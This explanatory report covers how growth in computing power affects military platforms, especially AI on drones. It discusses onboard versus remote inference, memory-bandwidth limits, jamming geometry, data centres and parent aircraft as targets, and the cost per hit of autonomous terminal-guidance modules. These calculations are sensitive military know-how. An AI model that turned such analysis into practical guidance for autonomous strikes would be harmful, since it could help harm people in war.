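# How continued growth in computing power shapes military platforms and their regulation

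## What is growing, and what counts as a military platform

A military platform is a vehicle or structure that carries sensors, weapons and crew or cargo, such as an aircraft, a ship, a tank, a missile or a drone. Almost every platform built today also carries computers, and the computers improve far faster than anything else on board. Chip makers have roughly doubled the number of transistors on a chip every two years for half a century. Airframes, hulls and engines change over decades, and so do government rules for buying, testing, exporting and restricting weapons. How much of the growth in computing reaches a platform depends on the type of platform and on which kind of computing power is growing.

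Congress wrote a narrower definition into *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code. It defines a "major system platform" as the highest-level structure of a major weapon system, one that other parts can be mounted on and that is not itself mounted on anything larger. By that test a fighter is a platform and the missile under its wing seems not to be, even though the missile has its own engine, sensor and computer. The everyday sense, which includes the missile, is more useful for thinking about computing because the designers of both must find room and electricity for a processor.

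Platforms differ widely in how long they take to build and how long they last. The US Air Force received its last B-52 bomber in 1962 and plans to keep the type flying into the 2050s. Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. The aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford took almost eight years from keel-laying to commissioning, and the US Navy expects about fifty years of service from such a ship. A workshop can assemble a small attack drone from hobby parts in less than a day, and the drone often flies only once. Drone builders can therefore use current chips, while the F-35's designers had to choose computers for an aircraft that would not fight for more than a decade.

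### The quantities behind "computing power"

People use "computing power" to mean at least six different things. The simplest is speed, measured in operations per second. Speed figures depend on the length of the numbers used, because a processor can perform many more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. Efficiency is speed divided by the electrical power the chip draws, measured in operations per second per watt. This is the same as operations per joule, because a watt is one joule per second. Performance per dollar is speed divided by price.

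Memory size limits how large an AI model a machine can hold. A model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a neural network, needs 4 gigabytes if each parameter takes half a byte. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, often limits how fast the model runs. A typical language model produces text one word fragment at a time and has to read essentially all its parameters for each fragment. On a small computer that moves 100 gigabytes per second, the 4-gigabyte model can therefore produce at most 25 fragments a second for a single user, even with a processor ten times as fast.

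Most headlines about AI computing are about the total stock of chips in a country or in the world. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026 at more than 15 million times the capacity of one H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. Together those chips need over 10 gigawatts of power.

These quantities grow at different rates. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses from a research group that tracks AI hardware, compared two measures of growth in the world's "compute" over one year. Capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, while capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold.

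### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

Moore's law does not directly concern any of the six. It is an observation about how many components manufacturers can economically fit on a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on chips with the lowest cost per component had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would take a chip from about 64 components to about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast to yearly doubling until about 1980 and doubling every two years after that. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive who was estimating chip performance. People have announced the law's end many times, mostly too early, though processor designers report that progress has run somewhat behind its pace since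 about 2010.

What turned more transistors into more useful work was a second regularity, which Robert Dennard of IBM described in 1974. A transistor that switches *f* times a second at voltage *V* draws power of roughly

P = C × V² × f

where *C* is its capacitance, a measure of how much charge it takes to switch. Now shrink the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by a factor *k*. Capacitance falls by *k*, the squared voltage falls by *k*², and the transistor can switch *k* times as fast. Power per transistor therefore falls by *k*². But *k*² times as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip as a whole draws the same power as before, with more transistors running at a higher speed. For about thirty years, buyers got faster computers without needing bigger power supplies.

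Dennard scaling broke down around 2005. Designers could no longer lower the voltage along with the dimensions, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With *V* fixed, the same shrink at the higher switching speed leaves each transistor's power unchanged but fits *k*² times as many transistors into the same area, so the heat per unit of area rises by a factor of *k*². No cooling system can keep up with that for long. Manufacturers mostly stopped raising clock speeds and used the extra transistors for multiple processor cores and for specialised circuits, such as the graphics chips that later proved good at running neural networks. Transistor counts kept rising. The work done per watt, on which platforms depend heavily, also kept improving, but more slowly.

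### What a doubling time implies

A quantity that grows steadily follows

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

where *N₀* is the starting value, *t* the number of years that have passed and *T* the doubling time. Small changes in *T* matter a great deal, because *T* sits in the exponent.

In 2010 the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues showed that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in computations per joule, had doubled about every 1.57 years for half a century, starting with vacuum-tube computers. In 2016 Koomey and Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time after 2000 had lengthened to about 2.6 years. Over ten years, the older rate gives about 83-fold growth (2^(10/1.57)) and the newer rate about 14-fold (2^(10/2.6)). Koomey's own figures are 100-fold and 16-fold because they use doubling times rounded to 1.5 and 2.5 years. The rounding changes the first result by more than a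 fifth, so such estimates are only approximate.

Over a thirty-year aircraft life, the old rate would multiply efficiency by about 565,000 and the new rate by about 3,000. Even at the slower rate, a computer chosen at the start of a fighter's life will look primitive by the end of it. But anyone who assumed in 2000 that the old rate would continue would have greatly overestimated later efficiency.

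The 2.6-year figure is an average over many kinds of machine, and a determined designer can improve faster than that for a while. The chip maker AMD made its laptop processors 31.7 times as efficient between 2014 and 2020, doubling their efficiency every 1.2 years on average.

An aircraft has to carry its own electricity supply, so efficiency matters more than raw speed in the computers it carries. As an illustration, a small drone with a 100-watt-hour battery that needs 200 watts to hover can fly for 30 minutes. Adding a computer that draws 10 watts shortens the flight by about a minute and a half. An H100, which draws up to 700 watts, would drain the battery in under seven minutes, even ignoring the weight of the chip and its cooling. The drone's designer therefore has almost no use for a new chip that doubles both speed and power draw, but one that matches the old speed at half the power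 would allow a longer flight or a second processor. Engineers call these constraints size, weight and power limits.

### More chips as well as better ones

AI hardware as a whole is growing much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The rate was about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

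Better chips account for only part of this growth. Epoch AI also reports that, in constant dollars, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. If total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods, but it suggests that more than half of the growth comes from higher spending.

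*AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, in the newsletter Superintelligence, reported an earlier Epoch study of the largest AI machines, whose performance also grew 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them rose 1.6-fold a year, so performance per chip also rose about 1.6-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 2.5 to 3 times as much electrical capacity by the end of 2026, which translates into roughly 4 times as much computing. This implies that computing per watt improves by something like 1.3 to 1.6 times in the year, and that the rest of the growth comes from new power stations and buildings.

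This pattern goes back to about 2010, when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips and found that larger training runs gave better results. Since then, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown much faster than the performance of individual chips, because developers link more chips together and run them for longer.

A company that wants more computing in a data centre can buy more racks and more power, but a fighter is limited to the power from the generators it was built with, and a small drone to its battery. The relevant measure for a computer inside a platform is therefore energy efficiency, which doubles every one to three years or so. The nine-month doubling time describes worldwide purchases of computing, and applying it to a missile's processor would greatly overestimate the improvement.

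### From missile guidance to commercial chips

Armed forces once led this market. Manufacturers first shipped integrated circuits, which put many connected transistors on one piece of silicon, in 1961. The US Department of Defense and NASA bought the entire output of that year and the next, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965) reported that many early chips had cost more than $100 each, which kept industrial and consumer buyers away. Missile designers could justify the price because separate transistors were heavier and drew more power. By 1965, the guidance system of the Minuteman II nuclear missile had become the largest single consumer of integrated circuits, according to JEDEC, the chip industry's standards body.

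Military spending also attracted private investment. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it funded by companies. Noyce had helped invent the integrated circuit and ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, so he was well informed but had a stake in the industry.

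The government's share of integrated circuit shipments then fell from 100% in 1962 to 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968, according to a table in History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*. Government purchases rose from $4 million to $115 million over those six years, but commercial demand grew faster, partly because large government orders had brought costs down.

The military's share of the chip market kept falling for decades. Radack, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study*, put the Pentagon's share of world chip output at just under 1%. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025), all government buyers, including the military, account for 1.0% of the $630.5 billion of chips sold worldwide in 2024. The figures from the 1960s cover only American shipments, so they are not strictly comparable with the later ones, but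 no adjustment would reverse the decline. World sales rose another 26% in 2025, to $795.6 billion, and WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market grows 26% in 2025 to $796 billion* (2026) attributes the growth particularly to data centres and AI systems.

The Pentagon tried to regain its lead through its Very High-Speed Integrated Circuit programme, which from 1979 to 1988 paid for advanced chips designed specifically for weapons. Engineers still build on the design tools it produced, but by the time the Pentagon closed the programme in 1990, commercial chips had moved ahead, according to the National Academies. Weapons need too few chips to support a production line of their own. One sealed carrier of 25 silicon wafers, the basic batch in a modern plant, yields about 100,000 small chips, which Radack and colleagues note is far more than most weapons programmes need. They estimate that a plant for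 the next generation of chips would cost over $10 billion and stay at the leading edge for about five years.

Leading chip firms now sometimes avoid Pentagon business because of its small orders, long timelines and security rules. The National Academies advise the Pentagon to become a "fast follower", which means adopting new commercial chips before any other military does. The advice is sensible, and it implies that phone makers and data-centre owners now determine how quickly the hardware used in weapons advances.

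### Training, inference and where they happen

AI uses computing for training and inference. In training, developers run large amounts of data through a neural network and adjust its parameters until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to find a vehicle in a camera image. Training a large model takes thousands of chips weeks or months and is over before any mission begins. A single inference takes a tiny fraction of that computation, but a moving weapon has to complete it within a fraction of a second and then run another for the next image.

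Growth in data-centre computing can improve military aircraft even though the data-centre hardware stays on the ground. The computing that developers use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A trained model is a file, and an air force can copy it onto ten thousand drones at almost no cost. Developers can also use more computing in training to get a better model of the same size, so a bigger data centre may improve a drone without any change to the drone's own chip.

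Inference can run on a processor aboard the platform (onboard computing) or on a machine elsewhere, perhaps in a data centre or a command vehicle (remote computing). With remote computing, the platform sends its data over a link and waits for the result. A drone may then be able to use a model far too large for its own processor, running in a truck a few kilometres away, but only while the link holds.

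## Onboard or remote: where a platform's computing can sit

A drone that loses its link can use only the computer it carries. Its designer therefore has to decide how much computing to put on board and how much to leave in a truck, on another aircraft or in a data centre. Weight, electricity, heat and price limit how much can go on board.

### The computing budget

An onboard computer shortens a quadcopter's flight through its weight as well as the power it draws. A quadcopter stays up by pushing air downwards, and the power it needs to hover grows with its weight to the power of 1.5. Suppose the drone from the earlier illustration, which has a 100-watt-hour battery and needs 200 watts to hover, weighs 1.5 kilograms. A 150-gram computer makes it 10% heavier and raises the hovering power to about 231 watts (200 × 1.1^1.5), which cuts flight time from 30 minutes to 26. If the computer also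 draws 25 watts, flight time falls to about 23 and a half minutes, so in this example the computer's weight shortens the flight more than its power use does.

The chip accounts for little of that weight. Packaging can make a chip ten times as heavy, according to *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The computer also needs a heat sink, because a processor turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat. A small heat sink that warms by 2 °C for each watt would hold a 25-watt chip 50 °C above the surrounding air, or at 85 °C on a 35 °C day. Most processors slow down automatically as they approach their temperature limit, so a computer that meets its deadlines in a cool laboratory may miss them in a desert. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on civilian drones, warns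 that these slowdowns make response times irregular just when a drone has the least margin for staying stable.

Cameras, radios and the flight controller use some of the weight and power available on a drone, leaving less for a computer that runs AI models. Price is also a constraint, since it makes little sense to put a $2,000 computer on a $500 attack drone that flies once, even if the drone could lift it.

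The smallest drones weigh tens of grams and have a few watts of power for everything, including their motors. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance* describes a controller that uses about 27,000 multiplications per run to keep several of these drones from colliding. By comparison, a language model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word fragment it produces.

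A large uncrewed aircraft can carry and power far more computing. The American MQ-9 Reaper can lift about 1,700 kilograms of equipment and weapons, and its generators supply a few tens of kilowatts, so a 100-watt computer makes almost no difference to it. The Reaper could even lift a data-centre server with eight H100 processors, which weighs about 130 kilograms, but the server would draw up to 10 kilowatts, leaving less electricity for the radar. It would also be hard to cool. At 7,600 metres the air is less than half as dense as at sea level, so a fan has to move more than twice the volume of air to carry away the same heat.

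A warship can carry and power still more computing. The newest American destroyers have three generators of 4 megawatts each. One of Nvidia's 72-processor racks draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1% of that total, and seawater can be used to cool it. The rack holds more than 13 terabytes of fast memory, enough for several very large AI models. A navy would still have to protect the rack from shock and salt and find enough spare electricity to run it alongside the radars, but weight and power do not rule it out as they do on a drone.

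### What the modules offer

Drone makers usually buy a module, a small board that combines a processor with memory. Nvidia's Jetson modules are the most widely fielded, according to *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Chinese and Russian forces use them too, despite American export restrictions. The table compares four Jetsons with a cheap rival from the Israeli company Hailo.

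| Computer | Peak operations per second | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Launch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano Super | 67 trillion (8-bit) | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | $249 (developer kit) |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 275 trillion (8-bit) | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | $1,999 (developer kit) |
| Jetson T4000 (2026) | 1,200 trillion (4-bit) | 64 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–70 W | $1,999 (module, in bulk) |
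| Jetson AGX Thor | 2,070 trillion (4-bit) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | $3,499 (developer kit) |
| Hailo-10H on a Raspberry Pi add-on board (2026) | 40 trillion (4-bit) | 8 GB | – | about 3 W | $130 (board) |

The operation counts overstate the hardware's practical speed. Nvidia's figures assume that software can skip half of the multiplications, which many programs cannot do, and a 4-bit count is roughly double the 8-bit count for the same chip. New products will also change the table. In August 2026 Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which *NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano 2 brings physical AI to drones and robots* (Daws, 2026) describes as a computer for drones, robots and vision systems. Other companies put the modules into tougher cases, which add weight not included in the bare module's specifications. One example is the Thor-based computer described in Military Embedded Systems' *7STARLAKE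 Unveils NV500 Military Jetson Thor Computer for AI-Driven Defense Applications*.

Thor's advertised computing rate is 31 times that of the Orin Nano Super, or about 15 times at equal precision, but its memory bandwidth is only 2.7 times as high. Bandwidth is often the better guide to how fast a language model runs.

### Memory bandwidth and reaction time

The rate at which a model can produce word fragments, or tokens, for one user has an upper limit:

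tokens per second ≤ B / (N × b)

Here *B* is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, *N* is the number of parameters the processor reads for each token, and *b* is the number of bytes per parameter. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit (half-byte) parameters on a 100 GB/s computer, the formula gives the earlier limit of 25 tokens a second. The same model could reach 68 tokens a second on Thor.

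Real programs fall short of the limit because the processor must also read data other than the parameters and rarely uses its full bandwidth. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* (2026) recommends Jetson modules for drones that must avoid obstacles and identify targets without waiting for the cloud. Whether a language model on such a module is fast enough depends on how far the drone flies before the model responds.

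If a model produces 25 tokens a second, a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 80 centimetres per token. A ten-token command takes 0.4 seconds, during which the drone flies 8 metres. If the model first writes 200 tokens of reasoning, the drone flies another 160 metres.

A quadcopter must adjust its motors hundreds of times a second to stay level, and it must process camera images several times a second to dodge a branch. Simple control software and small vision networks can run that fast. A language model of this size is better suited to decisions that can wait a few seconds, such as which of two roads to search.

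The formula also leaves out the time a model needs to process its input. Processing takes about two operations per parameter for each input token, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion operations for an image and instructions that together fill 1,000 tokens. This takes an Orin Nano Super around a second, because it can perform at most about 17 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

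Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) saw this effect in a much smaller model, with 256 million parameters, that they built to guide drones and ran on a Jetson AGX Orin. Most of the delay came from processing the image and text, and generating a few extra output tokens added little. They therefore gave the system a fast mode that issues short movement commands and a slower one that describes the scene and its hazards to an operator.

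Delays can grow quickly on other boards. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested generative models on an RB3, a small robotics board outside the Jetson family. The fastest took about four seconds per decision, and another took about seventeen. The tests concerned occasional mission decisions, not flight control, but the wait can matter even there. In one scenario, a drone with a limited battery would keep flying its old plan into a strong wind for seventeen seconds. The paper does not report energy use, so its results don't show how much running the models would shorten a flight.

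Delays are worst when a model barely fits in memory. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reports simulated flights with an 11-billion-parameter copilot. The copilot completed every mission when it ran in the cloud, but it took an average of 31.4 seconds to respond on a small graphics processor without enough memory. A designer choosing a model for such a processor therefore can't rely on cloud results alone.

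Frontier models, the most capable ones, are much bigger. Their developers now mostly keep the sizes secret, but Epoch AI lists the GPT-4 of June 2023 at 1.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, these would fill 900 gigabytes, seven times the memory of a Thor and over a hundred times that of an Orin Nano Super. If a module with 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth could hold such a model and had to read all of it for each token, each token would take more than three seconds.

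Many recent models avoid most of that reading by using only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, a Chinese model, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits it needs 15 gigabytes of memory, but the processor reads only about 1.5 gigabytes per token, so an AGX Orin could in principle produce more than a hundred tokens a second. All the parameters must still be stored, so memory size is the harder barrier to putting a frontier model on a drone.

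### From CSET's warning to GovAI's forecast

Miller and Lohn asked in 2023 whether the best AI models of the time could run on the machines that might use them. For drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds (25 kilograms), they looked at object detectors, which draw boxes around things in an image and name them. The largest detector in the YOLOv7 family scored about 57% on a standard measure of precision but needed a processor that small drones could neither lift nor power. The smallest was 25 times smaller, did 60 times fewer calculations and could run on board, but it scored 38.7%, about a third lower.

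Laboratory scores also overstated how well detectors worked in the field. Miller and Lohn cite a test in which detectors lost 40–45% of their performance on more realistic images, and they judge the open-source detectors of 2023 too unreliable for automatic targeting.

Part of their study is already out of date. They wrote that even the smallest model in Meta's LLaMa family, with about 7 billion parameters, exceeded the capacity of many data-centre processors. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size fits in the memory of a $249 board. The gap between detectors has persisted. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, writes that the best detectors for small devices still perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions.

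A study from GovAI, where Steckler is a research scholar, examines the same problem for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can handle many kinds of task. It considers a battlefield where drones cannot rely on a link to the cloud. It compares the models' abilities and speed with those of human drone pilots, and the models' memory and power needs with what different drones can carry. It then forecasts when a model as good as today's best could fit on board, assuming current hardware constraints and trends in model efficiency hold.

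Today's general-purpose systems are less capable and slower than human pilots. Small, narrow models respond quickly but cannot handle many complex battlefield decisions. Larger models can take context into account, but they have not yet performed reliably in varied conditions and are too slow for many drone tasks. GovAI still expects armed forces to field imperfect systems where mistakes matter less, for example on non-lethal missions or in places without civilians or friendly troops.

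GovAI finds that frontier models currently need more memory than drones have. It forecasts that systems as capable as today's frontier models are at least one to three years from fitting on most drones. Large, expensive aircraft will probably get sophisticated onboard autonomy earlier, and in small numbers, while mass-produced drones use narrower models.

The forecast covers only what a drone could physically carry. GovAI warns that effectiveness in combat will also require faster responses and better task performance, and fitting a model into memory guarantees neither. It advises the US military to keep training large numbers of human pilots, to test whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions, and to try several kinds of model and several places to run them. This advice fits the evidence, because a forecast about memory does not justify cutting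 pilot training.

Access to the models is a separate problem. Leading American AI companies keep their models' parameters private, do little to make the models run outside data centres and may not want copies in combat zones, where an enemy could steal them. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid these obstacles, but GovAI says the best ones are Chinese. It suggests that American developers consider building models for small computers and selling them to the military.

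### How fast smaller models catch up

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) compared the benchmark scores of open models released since 2023 with their sizes and found that performance per parameter doubled about every three months. At that rate, a developer could match a leading open model three months later with half as many parameters.

This rate gives a rough check on GovAI's forecast. Suppose that a frontier model needs 900 gigabytes of memory and that a drone's module has 8, of which 7 are free for the model. The model must shrink about 129-fold, which takes seven halvings, or 21 months at three months each. A 64-gigabyte module with 56 free needs only four halvings, or one year. Both results fall within GovAI's range. A frontier model four times as large would need only two more halvings, or another six months. A slower rate of halving would matter more, because every halving would take longer.

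Epoch AI found that, in August 2025, the best models that could run on a single top-end gaming card matched the best models of any size from six to twelve months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer.

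A gaming card is also more powerful than the computer a drone would typically carry. The RTX 5090, the card Epoch AI had in mind, has a power rating of 575 watts and a bandwidth of almost 1,800 GB/s. A Jetson T4000 has twice the memory and could hold the same models, but its bandwidth is less than a sixth as high, so a model that responds almost instantly on the gaming card may be too slow for use on a drone.

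According to Epoch AI, by October 2026 the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cyber tasks. The comparison includes models of any size, so the open-weight model that drone makers can download may be too large to run onboard a drone.

The halving applies to reasoning but not to the number of facts a model of a given size stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested how many facts 100 open-weight models, released from September 2023 to June 2026, had stored. If stored knowledge had followed the same trend as reasoning, where performance per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months, models of the same size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was about 1.6 points a year, which could not be distinguished from zero.

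How many stored facts an onboard model needs depends on the mission. A drone following a truck needs few, while one that has to recognise an unfamiliar radar or the markings of a local ambulance service needs more. A compressed model may misidentify such objects even if it reasons well. Engineers could load a reference database for the mission, but it would take up memory and take time to search.

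### Borrowing a computer over a link

A link to a remote computer adds delay. Sending a 100-kilobyte image over a 5-megabit-per-second link takes 0.16 seconds. Signal travel time adds almost nothing if the computer is in a command vehicle a few kilometres away, but almost half a second if the request and reply go through a geostationary satellite. The remote computer must then process the image, but it may still return a result sooner than an onboard one because data-centre processors have far more bandwidth.

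Designers can also split a model between the platform and a remote computer. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) tested a vision-language model with its image-processing part on a drone and its text-producing part in the cloud. The computing took about 2.1 seconds, not counting time on the radio link. That was 24% less than running the whole model on board, but much longer than running it all in the cloud. The split reduced the drone's peak graphics memory use from 854 to 472 megabytes, and the computing done in the cloud did not drain its battery.

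*CoDrone* (2025) describes software that divides the work among a drone, a nearby computer and the cloud as the network and surroundings change. It sends images in greyscale to reduce the amount of data. In tests, drones using the software flew farther and responded faster than those using rival systems. The tests did not include an enemy trying to cut the link. The software can adjust to a weak signal, but it has no good option if the signal is lost.

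A data centre can also help before take-off. In *Project Pilot*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs tested whether AI models could make a drone find and follow a person in an office. The models wrote software for five sub-tasks, such as mapping the rooms and detecting the person. On four of the five, Claude Fable 5's best attempts matched or beat the baseline that Andon Labs' staff had built with help from coding agents. On a real drone, the model followed its target well but steered into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway. By September, GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the whole benchmark, according to Bloj's *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (2026).

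The drones in Anthropic's tests flew slowly in a single office, so the results are weak evidence about combat. But they do suggest that a frontier model on the ground can get around the memory limit by writing a small program, so that the drone has to carry only that program.

Command and targeting systems rely much more heavily on remote computing because their users can wait for results. Palantir's Maven Smart System helps US forces find and process targets. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision raised the rate from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. This was far below the system's reported capacity, so target identification was probably no longer limiting the pace of strikes. Steckler adds that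 the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

If armed forces come to depend on such systems, data-centre computing becomes a military resource. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists as an open question how much the computing available for inference will shape a country's military advantage. OpenAI has an interest in the answer because it sells that computing.

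### Links and data centres as targets

Jamming is the cheapest way to separate a drone from a remote computer. In open space, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 20 kilometres from its command vehicle and 5 kilometres from an equally powerful jammer, it receives the jamming signal 16 times as strongly as the vehicle's. Directional antennas and rapid changes of frequency can offset some of the jammer's advantage, but that advantage grows with every kilometre the drone flies towards the enemy.

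In Ukraine, a growing number of drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. The cable could also connect a drone to a large computer at the operator's end, but the drone has to carry the spool, and the cable limits its range. An enemy can also trace radio links to their source. To avoid detection, units in Ukraine have lowered the resolution of the images their drones send back, according to Steckler. This would give a remote model less detail to work with, however large it is.

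A shared computer is also a single point of failure. If an enemy destroys a mobile data centre or cuts it off, every device that depends on it loses its AI functions at once, as Miller and Lohn pointed out in 2023.

Fixed data centres have already been attacked in wartime. Early in its 2022 invasion, Russia hit a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile, according to Microsoft. Ukraine had changed its law shortly before to let the government store data in commercial clouds, and it moved much of its data to servers abroad. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

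An operator can keep copies of a model in several countries, so the model can survive the loss of one building. The operator would still lose the processors there, which are much harder to replace, and would have to send requests to more distant sites. A targeting staff can tolerate the extra delay, but a drone that needs an answer within half a second may not be able to.

### Large aircraft that compute for small ones

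One compromise is to put the shared computer on a large "parent" aircraft, which flies behind a group of small drones and runs the models that they cannot run onboard. GovAI expects sophisticated autonomy to appear first on offboard computers and on small numbers of large, expensive systems. A parent aircraft fits both categories because it is large and expensive and carries the drones' offboard computer.

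The parent aircraft's height gives it a clear radio path to the drone. Over a smooth Earth, the line of sight between two antennas extends roughly 3.57 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are their heights in metres. A drone at 5 metres has a line of sight of about 19 kilometres to an antenna on a 10-metre mast and about 200 kilometres to a parent at 3,000 metres. The parent can also stay close enough to the drone to overpower a jammer. From 2 kilometres away, its signal reaches the drone 25 times as strongly as that of an equally powerful jammer at 10 kilometres.

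Sharing a processor also makes better use of its memory bandwidth. A 30-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter takes 15 gigabytes, too much for an Orin Nano Super. A parent with a Thor could hold the model and produce up to 18 tokens a second (273 gigabytes per second ÷ 15 gigabytes). If eight drones send requests at once, the processor can read each parameter once and use it for all eight, so each drone gets close to the full rate until the arithmetic units become the bottleneck. Giving all eight drones their own AGX Orins would cost about $16,000 at launch prices, compared with $3,499 for one Thor, and each drone would have to carry the extra weight.

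Concentrating the computing this way makes the parent a more valuable target than any of the drones it serves. It has to be large enough to carry the computer and a strong transmitter, and each transmission helps an enemy find it. Keeping it farther back can protect it but weakens the link. Defences can also protect it, but they add weight and cost.

The small drones therefore need enough computing of their own to keep operating if they lose contact with the parent. A modest detector and a navigation program may be enough to finish an attack on a target the parent has already chosen, or to fly home. Russia appears to have taken the opposite approach with its V2U drone, which does its computing on board and has no radio parts for operator control, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

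## Small drones that steer themselves when the link is cut

Most attack drones in Ukraine have a human pilot. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers it by radio into the target. If a jammer cuts the link a few seconds before impact, the drone usually misses. A small onboard computer can steer for those seconds, and both sides now fit such computers to cheap drones. Some Russian drones also appear to choose their own targets.

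### Why jamming made onboard computers worth buying

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for the think tank's early 2025 report *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Front-line operators told her that cheap FPV drones typically succeed in only 10 to 15% of missions. Even highly skilled pilots usually reach only 30 to 50%.

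Jamming is one of several reasons to build small drones that can steer themselves. Russian units protect valuable vehicles and positions with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second needs up to 15 seconds to cover that distance, and its pilot cannot steer it during that time. Bigger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings also block radio signals, especially when a drone drops low to attack. Even a working link can delay the signal by two to three seconds, long enough for a truck at 60 km/h to move 33 to 50 metres.

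An onboard computer helps with all of these problems because the drone needs no link in the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target from outside the jammer's range, and the computer steers the drone the rest of the way. Ukrainian recognition software once worked from about 300 metres, roughly the range of a portable jammer. By early 2025 its range averaged 1 km in combat and reached 2 km in good conditions, so the pilot could hand over control well before the drone entered the jammed area.

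Whether the computer is worth its price depends on how much it raises the hit rate. If a drone costs *C*, its module costs *m* and a fraction *p* of drones hit their targets, the average cost per hit is

(C + m) / p

The module lowers this cost if it multiplies the hit rate by more than 1 + m/C. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module, a camera with a small computer and software, costs around $50 to $100. Carnegie AI Safety's newsletter article *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* gives a higher price of $150 to $620 for the company's TFL-1 module.

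To pay for itself on a $500 drone, a $100 module has to raise the hit rate by a fifth, for example from 15% to 18%. A $620 module has to raise it from 15% to about 34%. For a pilot who already hits half the time, the $620 module cannot pay for itself, because the hit rate would have to exceed 100%. Jamming strengthens the case for a module because it hurts drones that need a pilot until impact much more than drones that can steer themselves at the end.

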